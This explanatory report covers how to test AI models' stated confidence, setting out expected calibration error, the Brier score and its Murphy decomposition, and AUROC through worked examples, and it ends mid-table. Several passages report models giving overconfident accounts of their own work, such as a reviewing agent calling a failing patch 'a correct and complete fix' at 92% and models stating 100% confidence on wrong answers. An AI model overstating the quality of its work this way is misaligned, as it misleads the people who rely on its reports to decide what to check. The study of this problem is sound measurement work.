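# Calibration of AI self-reported confidence: when a stated confidence is informative about task success

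## What is an AI system's stated confidence, and how can it be tested?

Stated confidence, also called verbalized or self-reported confidence, is the probability of success that an AI model gives in its output when asked. The task may be a trivia question, a calculation or a computer program, and the reply is usually a number from 0 to 100. Hedges such as "probably" also express confidence, and *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) treats them as a separate subtype. Numbers are easier to test because hedges must first be translated into probabilities. Checking a model's work takes time, and if stated confidence were high on good work and low on bad work, people could use it to decide what to check.

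Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, describe an engineer who wants an AI agent (a model that works through many steps, using tools such as a command line) to repair a fault in a login service. The model puts the chance of success at 72% before work on the patch begins and at 78% partway through. A reviewing agent built on the same model then reads the finished patch, calls it "a correct and complete fix" and gives it a 92% chance of success, but the patch fails.

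The patch's failure alone does not show that the 92% was wrong, because a 92% chance of success leaves an 8% chance of failure. A single outcome can refute a stated confidence only if it was 0% or 100%. One counterexample refutes a forecast of probability one, a principle of the statistician Philip Dawid's that comes up in *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (2023). This exception matters in practice for language models. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) found that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of exactly 100 on 68% of the questions in three standard benchmarks, and only 79% of those answers were right.

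Testing a stated confidence other than 0 or 1 requires a set of tasks. For each task, the tester records the stated confidence p and the outcome y, which is 1 if the task succeeded and 0 if it failed. The share of successes in the set is the base rate. If the stated confidences are accurate probabilities, the number of successes should be close to the sum of the p's. Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, calls this overall calibration. He regards it as a minimal sanity check because failing it discredits the forecasts, but a forecaster who knows very little can still pass.

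In the experiment by Kaddour and colleagues, reviewing agents built on OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex gave 100 finished patches an average 73% chance of working. If those estimates were calibrated, about 73 patches would have worked, but 35 did. If the tasks are independent, the standard deviation of the count is at most about 4.4, so chance would rarely move it more than nine from 73, far less than the gap of 38.

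Stated confidence is tested over many cases but used one case at a time, which is awkward. *Probabilities are single-case, or nothing* points out that one coin toss tells us nothing useful and ten thousand tosses will almost certainly come out near half heads, yet everyone who acts on a probability acts on a single case. The engineer has to decide about this particular patch. Other patches can help her interpret the 92%, but she must choose which ones count as similar, and Dawid argues that this choice (the "problem of the reference class") has no unambiguous solution.

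### What to settle before testing

A stated confidence has to refer to an event that someone can check. Kaddour and colleagues define theirs as the probability that an agent built on a given model will succeed at a task, given the information available when the question is asked. One run of the model gives the estimate and a separate run writes the patch, so the 92% was about another run's work.

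In question answering, the event being rated is usually that "your answer" is correct, and the stated confidence can depend on whose answer it appears to be. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, found that chat models were more confident in an answer when it was presented as their own earlier reply than when it was part of the user's message. The confidence scale also needs a definition. One typical prompt, which *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) prints in full, asks for an integer based on how likely the answer is to be correct, and then describes 70 as "moderately confident". That description only loosely links 70 to being right seven times in ten.

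Success must be checked independently of the model's report. For code, the check can be a set of tests that the reviewing agent cannot see. For factual questions, it is normally a comparison with a reference answer, and such comparisons go wrong surprisingly often. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 on 100 trivia questions and then inspected every answer that the automatic grader had marked wrong. The grader had treated "Hazell" and "James Hazell" as different answers. One reference answer credited the tennis player Jimmy Connors with ten Grand Slam titles, when the model's figure of eight was correct. After they corrected the grading and excluded one disputed question, accuracy rose from 86% to 91% for DeepSeek and from 88% to 92% for Claude, which eliminated roughly a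 third of the apparent errors. When a correct, high-confidence answer is marked wrong, it looks like overconfidence, so these grading mistakes make a model's reports seem worse than they are.

A model's base rate of success depends on the set of tasks. On SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of substantial changes to software projects, Kaddour and colleagues measured success rates of 35% for GPT-5.2-Codex, 27% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 22% for Gemini 3 Pro. On Meyer and colleagues' trivia questions, success rates were above 90%. A model that stated 75% confidence on every task would look badly overconfident on the first set and underconfident on the second.

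Then there is the wording of the question. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked five small Qwen2.5 models for their confidence in three formats:

- an integer from 0 to 100;
- one of five labels, running from "certain" to "no idea";
- a choice between answering and passing, with +1 for a correct answer, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for a pass.

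If all three formats measured the same thing, the questions would rank in much the same order under each. The rank correlations (1 means the same order, 0 no relation) ran from −0.07 to 0.25, below the minimum of 0.60 that the experimenters had set in advance. In the third format, a model with probability p of being right scores p − 2(1 − p) on average by answering. This is positive only when p is above two thirds, so a model that is 90% confident should always answer. The models stated a confidence of 90 or more in 13,121 of 15,000 replies, but they passed on 27% of those questions.

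Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) found milder effects in *Calibration Is Not Enough*. Stated confidence stayed fairly stable when the scale or vocabulary of the question changed, but less so when the prompt offered verbal options, and models of up to 32 billion parameters handled these changes worse. This is compatible with the Qwen result, since the Qwen models have at most 7 billion parameters and the three formats differ in kind. But the effect persists in stronger models. When Meyer and colleagues held each answer fixed and asked about it again in equivalent words, the stated confidence crossed 80% for between 4% and 9% of the answers. Dai and Wang found that each of six models, including GPT-5.2, used just three values for at least 78% of its replies on a 0–100 scale, and that a 0–20 scale separated right answers from wrong ones somewhat better.

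A model's stated confidence can vary widely depending on when it is asked. Kaddour and colleagues asked before the attempt, when the agent could read the code but not change it; at three checkpoints, after 25%, 50% and 75% of the agent's steps; and after the attempt, with the finished patch in view. These estimates can help decide whether to start, whether to stop early and whether to accept the result, respectively. For Claude Opus 4.5, the average estimate was 58% at the first checkpoint, 17% at the third and 61% from the agents that reviewed the finished patches. The tasks were the same each time and 27% of them succeeded, so the model was overconfident at the first checkpoint and in review, but underconfident at the third checkpoint.

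### The report as an instrument reading

These tests don't require the model to believe anything. A barometer can be judged by how often rain follows a low reading, and a stated confidence can be judged in the same way, by its statistical relation to outcomes. Dawid's approach already treats forecasts like this. It compares the forecast probabilities with what happened, without assuming that each event has a "true probability".

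A measure of stated confidence can also be invalid, and researchers should check for this before interpreting the results. Cacioli (2026), in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, applied a validity screen from psychological testing to seven small chat models on 524 trivia questions. All seven failed on the numeric scale, with stated confidence stuck near the top. *Before You Interpret the Profile* (2026) argues for such screening by analogy with clinical questionnaires, and notes that earlier studies of model confidence had skipped it.

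One objection is that a number produced as text is not a probability. A language model writes by computing a probability for every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one) and drawing one of them. It printed "92" because "92" was a likely continuation of the text, which need not have any connection with patches. A second draw might have produced "85". Keeling and Street (2024) develop the philosophical version of this objection in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*. They conclude that it is plausible that language models have credences, or degrees of belief, but that the evidence is inconclusive. They argue that even if credences exist, a reported number cannot directly reveal one, because sampling leaves it to chance which number appears.

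Even granting all of this, an engineer can use the stated confidence as a signal, much as she reads temperature from the height of a mercury column. If patches rated 92% work about 92 times in 100, she can use the rating to judge how likely a patch is to work. She can treat scatter between repeated draws as ordinary measurement noise and estimate its size by asking again. Keeling and Street consider the view that researchers are merely eliciting useful probabilities through an observable signal, and reject it as an account of what researchers mean. Many of them want honest models, which report their own internal state faithfully, and a model could pass every test against outcomes by imitating a well-calibrated person. That seems right about honesty, but a good imitation is enough for predicting whether a patch will work.

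The instrument view is limited because a record of past readings covers only the conditions in which it was collected. People trust a barometer in a new place because they know why it works, but nobody has comparable knowledge of how a model's stated confidence is produced. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) investigates whether these numbers reflect an evaluation of the answer or only the fluency of the text. Until that is clearer, a new kind of task requires a new record.

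### Three founding papers

The present line of work goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), which tested whether Anthropic's models, the largest with 52 billion parameters, could evaluate their own answers. The researchers showed a model one of its answers and measured the probability it assigned to the word "True", which they called P(True). They also trained models to predict, before answering, the probability that they would get a question right, which they called P(IK), for "I know". P(True) distinguished right answers from wrong ones, and did so better when the model could first see several of its own attempts. P(IK) carried over only partly to new kinds of task, where it was poorly calibrated. The researchers acknowledged that P(IK) might partly reflect how hard a question is for anyone, rather than whether this particular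 model can answer it.

Both quantities came from inside the model, whereas Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to state its confidence in its written output. The training set had about 10,000 addition and subtraction problems, each with GPT-3's own answer and a confidence label equal to its actual success rate on that type of problem. They then tested it on other arithmetic. On questions with several correct answers, the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome was 0.22, against 0.34 for giving every question the same confidence. On multiplication and division, the trained confidence was no better than the constant (0.155 against 0.153). Lin and colleagues considered whether GPT-3 was only imitating human confidence, and argued that copied confidence would not fit because GPT-3's strengths in arithmetic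 differ too much from people's.

*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) tested the confidence that models state when prompted, without training them to state it. The models were ChatGPT, GPT-4, two versions of Claude and Llama 2, and each answered three sets of factual questions. Some prompts asked for the answer and its probability together, and others asked for the probability in a second turn. The stated probabilities were usually closer to the actual success rates than estimates based on how often a model gave the same answer when sampled repeatedly. For ChatGPT on trivia, the average gap was 0.068 for stated probabilities and 0.140 for the sampling estimates. The gap for stated probabilities fell to 0.050 when the prompt asked for two guesses with a probability for each. However, Claude 1's stated probabilities were worse than its sampling estimates on science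 questions, and the benefit for Llama 2 was inconsistent.

### Other confidence signals

Most studies compare stated confidence with at least one other measure. One such measure is token probability, the probability that the model assigns internally to the text of its answer. Lin and colleagues pointed out that its main defect is that it applies to a particular wording, so a claim that can be phrased in many ways may get a low probability in each. It also depends on the text that comes before the answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, scored identical answers from five open models after a bare question and again inside the prompt that had originally produced them. The average score was 0.15 after the bare question and 0.73 inside the original prompt. Stated confidence was better on average than token probability at ranking right answers above wrong ones in the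 first setting, and worse in the second.

P(True) avoids the paraphrase problem because it is the probability the model assigns to a verdict on the answer. Measuring it normally requires access to token probabilities. Where a company does not provide these, Tian and colleagues estimated P(True) from repeated verdicts. Meyer and colleagues instead had the model report P(True) as a number, which is hard to distinguish from confidence stated after the attempt.

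Sampling agreement measures how often a model gives the same answer when asked the same question many times. If a model names David Fincher as the director of *Fight Club* in 95 of 100 tries, the signal is 95%. This method needs more computation but no special access. The signal is misleadingly high when the model makes the same mistake every time. In the trivia test by Meyer and colleagues, DeepSeek repeated four of its nine errors in all three extra attempts, and Claude repeated two of its eight.

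Finally, researchers train classifiers on a model's activations, the internal numerical states it produces while processing text. This requires access to the model's internals, which limits its practical use, as Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) observe in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that such classifiers had lower calibration error than stated confidence, and that their error was lower after the model had answered than before. The comparison with stated confidence is a little unfair, since only the classifier learns from labeled examples.

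These signals can disagree. In the small Qwen models, Ghosh and colleagues found almost no relation between stated confidence and the other two signals they measured, sampling agreement and activation classifiers (a pooled rank correlation of 0.09). Those two agreed moderately with each other, partly because the team had trained the classifiers to predict whether repeated answers would differ, not whether they were correct.

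## What does calibration measure, and what does it leave out?

A model's stated confidence is calibrated if, at every level of confidence the model uses, the share of tasks that succeed equals that level. Writing c for the stated confidence and y for the outcome, the condition is

P(y = 1 | c) = c, for every value of c that the model gives.

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with 100 predictions, each with a confidence of 0.8, of which 80 should be right. This condition is stricter than Dawid's overall calibration, which compares only the average confidence with the overall success rate. Suppose a model gives 0.3 to fifty tasks, 45 of which succeed, and 0.9 to another fifty, 15 of which succeed. Its average confidence is 0.6 and 60 of the 100 tasks succeed, so it is calibrated overall even though it gives lower confidence to the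 group that succeeds more often.

Three imaginary models show what calibration does and does not capture. They attempt the same 100 tasks and succeed on the same 60. Fifty of the tasks are easier, and 45 of those succeed. The other fifty are harder, and 15 of those succeed. The models differ only in the confidence they give:

- Model A gives 0.6 to every task.
- Model B gives 0.9 to the easier tasks and 0.3 to the harder ones.
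- Model C gives 0.99 to the easier tasks and 0.80 to the harder ones.

Models A and B are perfectly calibrated. Model C is overconfident by 0.09 on the easier tasks and by 0.50 on the harder ones.

### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

A reliability diagram plots success rate against stated confidence. The tester sorts the tasks into bins of similar confidence, such as 0.7 to 0.8, and draws one point per bin. The points fall on the diagonal if the confidence is calibrated and below it if the model is overconfident. Model A has a single point, at 0.6 on both axes, and Model B has two points on the diagonal. Model C's points lie below the diagonal, and the one for the harder tasks (confidence 0.80, success rate 0.30) is far below it. As Guo and colleagues note, the diagram does not show how many tasks are in each bin, so a point far from the diagonal could represent a few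 tasks or thousands. Many testers therefore print a histogram of the bin counts underneath.

Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number, the average distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of tasks in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |success rate in bin b − mean confidence in bin b|,

where n_b is the number of tasks in bin b and N is the total. Models A and B have an ECE of 0. For Model C it is 0.5 × 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.295. Guo and colleagues also describe a maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, for cases where the worst error matters more than the average. Model C's is 0.50.

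Model C's average confidence is 0.895, which exceeds the base rate by 0.295, the same as its ECE. Average overconfidence equals ECE when a model is overconfident in every bin, because the gaps all have the same sign. The two differ when a model is overconfident in some bins and underconfident in others. For example, the model that ranks its tasks backwards has no overconfidence on average but an ECE of 0.6.

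### How bins and small samples distort ECE

Errors in opposite directions cancel if they fall into the same bin. A model might state a confidence of 0.62 on the easier tasks above and 0.58 on the harder ones. With ten bins of equal width, a boundary at 0.6 separates the two groups, and the ECE is 0.28. With nine bins, both groups fall into the bin from 0.56 to 0.67, where the average confidence and the success rate are both 0.6, so the ECE is 0.

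Results from real data can be almost as fragile. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, plotted 86 forecasts of rain at Niamey in Niger and got drastically different reliability diagrams with nine, ten and eleven bins. For language models, Dai and Wang calculated ECE several ways from the same GPT-5.2 answers and confidences on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The ECE was 0.082 with ten bins of equal width, 0.095 with fifteen and 0.102 with twenty. With ten bins that each held the same number of answers, it was 0.051, half the highest figure. An ECE is therefore hard to interpret without its binning scheme, and comparing ECEs from studies that binned differently is risky. Comparisons within a study are safer. Dai and Wang's confidence scales ranked in the same order with ten, fifteen and twenty bins.

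Splitting a bin can never lower the measured ECE, since it only stops errors from cancelling. But smaller bins are noisier, so more bins are not always better. If a perfectly calibrated model assigns 0.8 confidence to ten tasks, the number of successes will often be seven or nine, and the gap between confidence and success rate will average about 0.10. With 100 tasks it averages about 0.03. Because ECE takes the absolute value of each gap, these chance errors add up across bins. Models A and B have an ECE of exactly 0 only because the example fixes the outcomes. On a fresh draw of 100 similar tasks, each would typically have an ECE of 0.03 or 0.04.

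Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) measured this bias in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* by simulating a perfectly calibrated image classifier a million times, with 200 cases and fifteen bins in each run. The standard calculation systematically produced large errors. The bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models, but for others the calculation could overestimate or underestimate the error. Too few bins hide real errors and too many add noise, and the best number of bins increases with sample size. Bins with equal numbers of cases gave less biased results than bins of equal width.

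Some newer methods don't require the tester to choose bins. Dimitriadis and colleagues start with each distinct confidence value as its own group and merge neighboring groups wherever the success rate falls as confidence rises. This assumes that higher confidence never goes with a lower success rate, which is usually reasonable, but the procedure would merge the backwards model's two groups and treat its confidence as uninformative. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) uses no bins. It fits a correction to some of the data and measures how much the correction improves the predictions on the rest. Because the correction can miss part of the error, this estimate is too low on average, whereas binned ECE tends to be too high.

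Stated confidence is often easier to group because models use so few distinct values. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) reports that Qwen3-32B gave at most 12 distinct values on any of four datasets. A tester can then treat each value as its own group instead of binning, although rarely used values may still have too few tasks to estimate accuracy reliably.

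Pooling different kinds of task can also hide errors. Model A is calibrated on the full set of 100, but it is underconfident by 0.3 on the easier half and overconfident by 0.3 on the harder half. Measured separately, each half would have an ECE of 0.3. ECE therefore depends on the set of tasks, as the base rate does, and the differences can be large. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, asked language models to label text and state their confidence. Claude Opus 5 had an ECE of 0.046 when labeling politeness and 0.514 when labeling empathy in peer-support conversations.

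### The Brier score

Even with better estimates, Models A and B would both still have an ECE of 0. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) make the general point that a model can reach zero ECE by giving every answer a confidence equal to its overall accuracy, so that right and wrong answers get the same confidence.

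The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for evaluating forecasters, does distinguish the two models. It is the average of (c − y)² over all tasks, so 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst. Model A scores 0.4² = 0.16 on each of its 60 successes and 0.6² = 0.36 on each of its 40 failures, so its average is 0.24. Model B averages 0.09 on the easier tasks and 0.21 on the harder ones, for an overall score of 0.15. Model C averages 0.098 and 0.46, for an overall score of about 0.279.

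The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster who wants the lowest expected loss can do no better than to state the true probability. If a task succeeds with probability p and the model states c, the expected loss is

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c²

= p(1 − p) + (c − p)².

The first term in the second line does not depend on c, and the second term is zero only when c = p. No other stated confidence scores as well, so the rule is *strictly* proper.

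Some sensible-looking penalties lack this property. Suppose the penalty were the absolute difference between c and y. For a task with a 60% chance of success, stating 0.6 would give an average penalty of 0.48, while stating 1 would give only 0.40. A model trained on that penalty would learn to exaggerate. ECE has a different weakness because it doesn't reward distinguishing easier tasks from harder ones. If half the tasks had a 90% chance of success and half had a 30% chance, stating those probabilities would score 0, but so would stating 0.6 for every task.

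The logarithmic score is also strictly proper. Its penalty is −log c for a success and −log(1 − c) for a failure, so a single failure at 100% confidence makes the total infinite. This would happen with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was often wrong when it stated 100% confidence. The Brier score's penalty is at most 1 for any task.

The two-line formula also shows how stating only high numbers increases expected loss. Wang and colleagues prove that if a model never states a value within δ of the true probability p, its expected loss is at least δ² above the unavoidable p(1 − p). If a model never goes below 0.9, its expected loss on a task with a 30% chance of success is at least 0.21 + 0.36 = 0.57, compared with 0.21 if it stated 0.3.

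### Murphy's decomposition

A Brier score mixes several things, and in 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to separate them. Take all the tasks that received the same confidence c, and let f be their success rate. By the same algebra as before, their average loss is f(1 − f) + (c − f)². Averaging the second part over all tasks gives the reliability error, a squared version of what ECE measures. The first part depends on how well the confidence levels sort the tasks. If every level has the same success rate, it averages ō(1 − ō), where ō is the base rate. If the success rates differ, the average is lower by exactly their variance, which follows from a standard result called the law of total variance. *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (2026) sets out this short derivation. The result is

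Brier score = reliability error − resolution + uncertainty,

where

- reliability error is the average of (c − f)²;
- resolution is the average of (f − ō)², the spread of the success rates around the base rate;
- uncertainty is ō(1 − ō), which depends only on the base rate.

For the three models, uncertainty is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Model B's success rates of 0.9 and 0.3 each lie 0.3 from the base rate, so its resolution is 0.3² = 0.09. Model C divides the tasks in the same way, so it has the same resolution. Its reliability error is 0.5 × 0.09² + 0.5 × 0.50² = 0.129.

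| Model | Confidence given | ECE | Reliability error | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| B | 0.9 and 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| C | 0.99 and 0.80 | 0.295 | 0.129 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.279 |

Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, gives a more intuitive reading, in which each term is a difference between two Brier scores. Replacing each of Model C's confidences with the success rate observed at that level changes 0.99 to 0.9 and 0.80 to 0.3. This produces Model B and improves the score by 0.279 − 0.15 = 0.129, the reliability error. Replacing every confidence with the base rate then produces Model A and worsens the score by 0.24 − 0.15 = 0.09, the resolution. Model A's score of 0.24 is the uncertainty.

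So Model C's stated confidence contains all the information in Model B's. Someone with a record of Model C's past results can read 0.80 as 0.3 and use the two models interchangeably (later parts of the report return to this correction, called recalibration). Someone without the record would be badly misled, accepting harder tasks as 80% likely to succeed when 70% of them fail. A reader can take Model A's number at face value, but if they already know the base rate, they learn nothing from it about any single task. If they can check only 50 of the 100 results, Model A's number doesn't help them choose which ones. The numbers from Models B and C both identify the harder tasks, where 35 of the 40 failures are.

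Model A's score of 0.24 would not always be a bad sign. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) points out that even perfect predictions score close to ō(1 − ō) when the true risks are all close to the average. If every task had a 60% chance of success, no forecaster could beat Model A. We can call Model A uninformative only because Model B shows that the tasks can be sorted by their chance of success.

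Resolution is also incomplete, because it ignores whether success rises or falls with stated confidence. The backwards model has the same success rates as Model B, 0.9 and 0.3, so its resolution is also 0.09. Its mistake appears only in the reliability error, which is 0.36 and brings its Brier score to 0.51. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) gives the extreme case of a classifier that is certain and wrong every time, which has both the highest possible resolution and the highest possible reliability error. AUROC, which the next section covers, does depend on the direction of the relationship.

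### Comparing Brier scores

Since uncertainty depends on the base rate, a lower Brier score does not necessarily mean more informative confidence when two models differ in accuracy, even if they answered the same questions. On one of Ibrahim and Zaki's tasks, on changes in the meaning of words, Gemini 3.1 Pro had a Brier score of 0.129 and Claude Sonnet 5 had 0.135. Gemini was right on 84.9% of the questions, so a constant confidence of 0.849 would have scored 0.128, about the same as its stated confidences. Sonnet was right on 82.3%, so a constant confidence of 0.823 would have scored 0.146. By this measure, only Sonnet's stated confidences were better than a constant, which has no information about individual questions, and Gemini's lower score came from its higher accuracy.

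A lower Brier score doesn't necessarily mean better calibration either, because the improvement can come from resolution instead. Models A and B are the simplest case, with identical calibration but Brier scores of 0.24 and 0.15. *On Verbalized Confidence Scores for LLMs* (2024) makes the same point about language models.

Murphy's formula is exact when the tester groups tasks by their individual confidence values, but only approximate when the tester groups them into bins. Siegert explains that binning replaces each confidence with the average for its bin, so the three terms add up to the score of those averages. The discrepancy is usually small. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), which used ten bins, it was between 0.003 and 0.006 for stated confidence.

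### A matched comparison of three signals

A study of small Qwen2.5 models by Ghosh and colleagues shows the difference between calibration and resolution. They compared the calibration of stated confidence, agreement among ten sampled answers, and the activation classifier. They had predicted that sampling agreement would be the best calibrated and stated confidence the worst. In the main test, the ECEs were 0.043 for sampling agreement, 0.037 for the classifier and 0.036 for stated confidence, too close to tell apart. Each signal was available for a different set of questions, so they repeated the comparison on the 842 questions that had all three. The models had answered 28% of these correctly.

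| Signal | ECE (15 bins) | ECE (10 bins) | Reliability error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.037 | 0.033 | 0.002 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Activation classifier | 0.050 | 0.034 | 0.002 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Sampling agreement | 0.070 | 0.068 | 0.008 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Stated confidence had the lowest ECE but the worst Brier score of the three signals, while sampling agreement had the highest ECE but the best Brier score. A constant confidence equal to the base rate of 0.28 would have had a Brier score of about 0.202. Stated confidence improved on that by 0.031 and sampling agreement by 0.056. Sampling agreement's reliability error was 0.006 larger than stated confidence's, but its resolution was 0.032 higher. Someone who chose a signal by ECE alone would therefore have picked the least informative one. The ECE comparison also depended on the number of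 bins, as the classifier's ECE was clearly worse than stated confidence's with fifteen bins but almost the same with ten.

The low ECE is weak evidence of the models' own ability to state accurate probabilities, because the team had already calibrated the stated confidence. They assigned a fixed probability to each label in the models' five-label replies, then adjusted the results separately for each combination of model and question set. The adjusted confidence clustered near the base rate, and in nine of the ten combinations it never rose above 0.50. This pattern resembles Model A. The same models' replies on the 0–100 scale were mostly 90 or higher, which would have been far too confident on questions like these.

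Even the resolution of 0.032 may overstate how informative stated confidence is. The 842 questions come from ten combinations that differ in difficulty, and the adjustment used each combination's own results. If confidence reflected only the overall difficulty of each combination, it would still have some resolution in the pooled data, but it wouldn't help anyone choose between two questions in the same combination.

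The twofold gap in resolution comes from one family of small models and from ten of the study's thirty combinations, so the ratio could well differ elsewhere. Sampling agreement also takes about ten times as much computation. But other evidence also points to low resolution in stated confidence. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* decomposed the Brier scores of two reasoning models without first correcting their stated confidence. In both, stated confidence had a high reliability error and low resolution, while a classifier reading the model's activations had almost no reliability error and higher resolution. Correcting the stated numbers could remove the reliability error but not the low resolution, because any correction based only on those numbers must treat two tasks with the same stated confidence identically.

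## How does good calibration separate successes from failures?

Calibration checks group tasks by stated confidence. Grouping the same tasks by outcome instead gives two distributions of the model's stated confidence, one for the tasks that succeeded and one for those that failed. If the two distributions are identical, the confidence stated for a task doesn't help predict its outcome.

In the 100-task example, Model B gives 0.9 to 45 of the 60 successes (75%) but to only 5 of the 40 failures (12.5%), and it gives 0.3 to the rest. Model C divides the successes and failures in the same proportions, but gives 0.99 instead of 0.9 and 0.80 instead of 0.3. Model A gives 0.6 to every task, so its confidence does not distinguish successes from failures.

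### Discrimination and AUROC

Discrimination is how well stated confidence ranks successes above failures, regardless of the actual confidence values. *Improving Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Language Models* (2025) compares it to metacognitive sensitivity in psychology, which is how well people's confidence ratings distinguish their right answers from wrong ones.

The standard measure of how well confidence separates successes from failures is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. If someone accepts every task whose confidence reaches some threshold, the hit rate is the share of successes they accept, and the false alarm rate is the share of failures they accept. The curve plots the hit rate against the false alarm rate as the threshold falls from the top of the scale to the bottom. The Met Office's *Relative operating characteristic (ROC)* gives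 an example in which predicting unusually high temperatures over North America whenever their forecast probability exceeds 40% produces a hit rate of 44% and a false alarm rate of 15%. For forecasts no better than guessing, the two rates are equal at every threshold, so the curve is a diagonal line with an area of 0.5 beneath it. A ranking that puts every success above every failure has an area of 1.

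This area is the AUROC, which equals the chance that a random success received higher confidence than a random failure, with ties counting half. The example has 60 × 40 = 2,400 pairs of a success and a failure. Under Model B, the success has the higher confidence in 45 × 35 = 1,575 pairs, the two tie in 750, and the failure has the higher confidence in 75. The AUROC is therefore (1,575 + 375) / 2,400 = 0.8125. Model C orders every pair the same way Model B does, so its AUROC is also 0.8125. Under Model A every pair ties, which gives 0.5. The backwards model, which swaps Model B's two numbers, has an AUROC of 0.1875, far worse than guessing.

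Model B's AUROC of 0.8125 would be a good result for a real model. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviewed published AUROCs for several kinds of confidence signal and found that most were between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions.

AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences. A strictly increasing change of scale, such as one that turns Model C's 0.80 and 0.99 into Model B's 0.3 and 0.9, preserves that order, including any ties, so it doesn't change AUROC. *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026), which tested eight models as agents acting in an environment, used a correction of this type. It converts each confidence to log-odds, multiplies by a constant a, adds another constant and converts back. If a is positive, applying the same correction to every task can improve calibration but can't change how the tasks rank. If a is zero, every task gets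 the same confidence and AUROC becomes 0.5.

An order-preserving correction is guaranteed to leave AUROC unchanged only if it applies to the confidence itself. Temperature scaling, a common correction for token probabilities, instead divides the model's raw scores for all the answer options by a constant. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, state that it leaves AUROC unchanged. That is true with two answer options, but not always with the four they used. Suppose a model's probabilities for the four options are 0.50, 0.50, 0 and 0 on one question, and 0.49, 0.17, 0.17 and 0.17 on another. Halving the temperature leaves the top probability at 0.50 on the first question but raises it to about 0.73 on the second. This reverses the order of the two questions by confidence, which can change AUROC.

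### How calibration limits the separation

Calibration and discrimination are different properties, but a calibrated model's discrimination depends entirely on how much its confidence varies. Let C be the stated confidence, Y the outcome and π the base rate, and write E for an average over tasks. If the model is calibrated, its average confidence equals the base rate, so E[C] = π. Of the tasks with confidence c, a share c succeed, which means that E[CY] = E[C²]. Therefore

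mean confidence on successes = E[CY] / π = E[C²] / π

mean confidence on failures = (E[C] − E[CY]) / (1 − π) = (π − E[C²]) / (1 − π).

Subtracting the second from the first gives

difference = (E[C²] − π²) / (π(1 − π)) = Var(C) / (π(1 − π)).

Model B's average confidence is 0.75 on successes and 0.375 on failures, a difference of 0.375. Its confidence is always 0.3 away from the mean of 0.6, so its variance is 0.09. Dividing this by 0.24, the variance of the outcomes, also gives 0.375.

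For a calibrated model, Var(C) is the resolution in Murphy's decomposition and π(1 − π) is the uncertainty. The difference in mean confidence between successes and failures is therefore the fraction of the uncertainty that the stated confidence removes. Statisticians call this difference Tjur's coefficient of discrimination. *Visualizing a marker's degrees of necessity and of sufficiency* (Gleiss, 2025) calculates it for a model that used age to predict which of 578 Covid-19 patients would die in hospital. The average predicted risk was 0.331 for patients who died and 0.115 for survivors. The difference of 0.22 is close to the share of variation that age explains, which Gleiss calculated as 0.23.

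A similar formula holds for AUROC. If D is the average absolute difference in confidence between two randomly drawn tasks, a calibrated model has

AUROC = ½ + D / (4π(1 − π)).

Model B gives two random tasks different confidences half the time, and those confidences differ by 0.6, so D is 0.3 and the formula gives an AUROC of 0.8125. *Model selection with Gini indices under auto-calibration* (2022) proves the corresponding result for the Gini index, which equals twice the AUROC minus one when outcomes are 0 or 1.

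A calibrated model separates successes from failures only to the extent that its confidence varies. Suppose a calibrated model's confidence is 0.9 on half its tasks and 1.0 on the other half. Its average confidence is about 0.953 on successes and 0.9 on failures, a difference of only 0.053.

Without calibration, varying the confidence guarantees nothing. The backwards model varies its confidence as much as Model B does, but its average confidence is higher on failures:

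| Model | Mean confidence on successes | Mean confidence on failures | Difference | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.5 |
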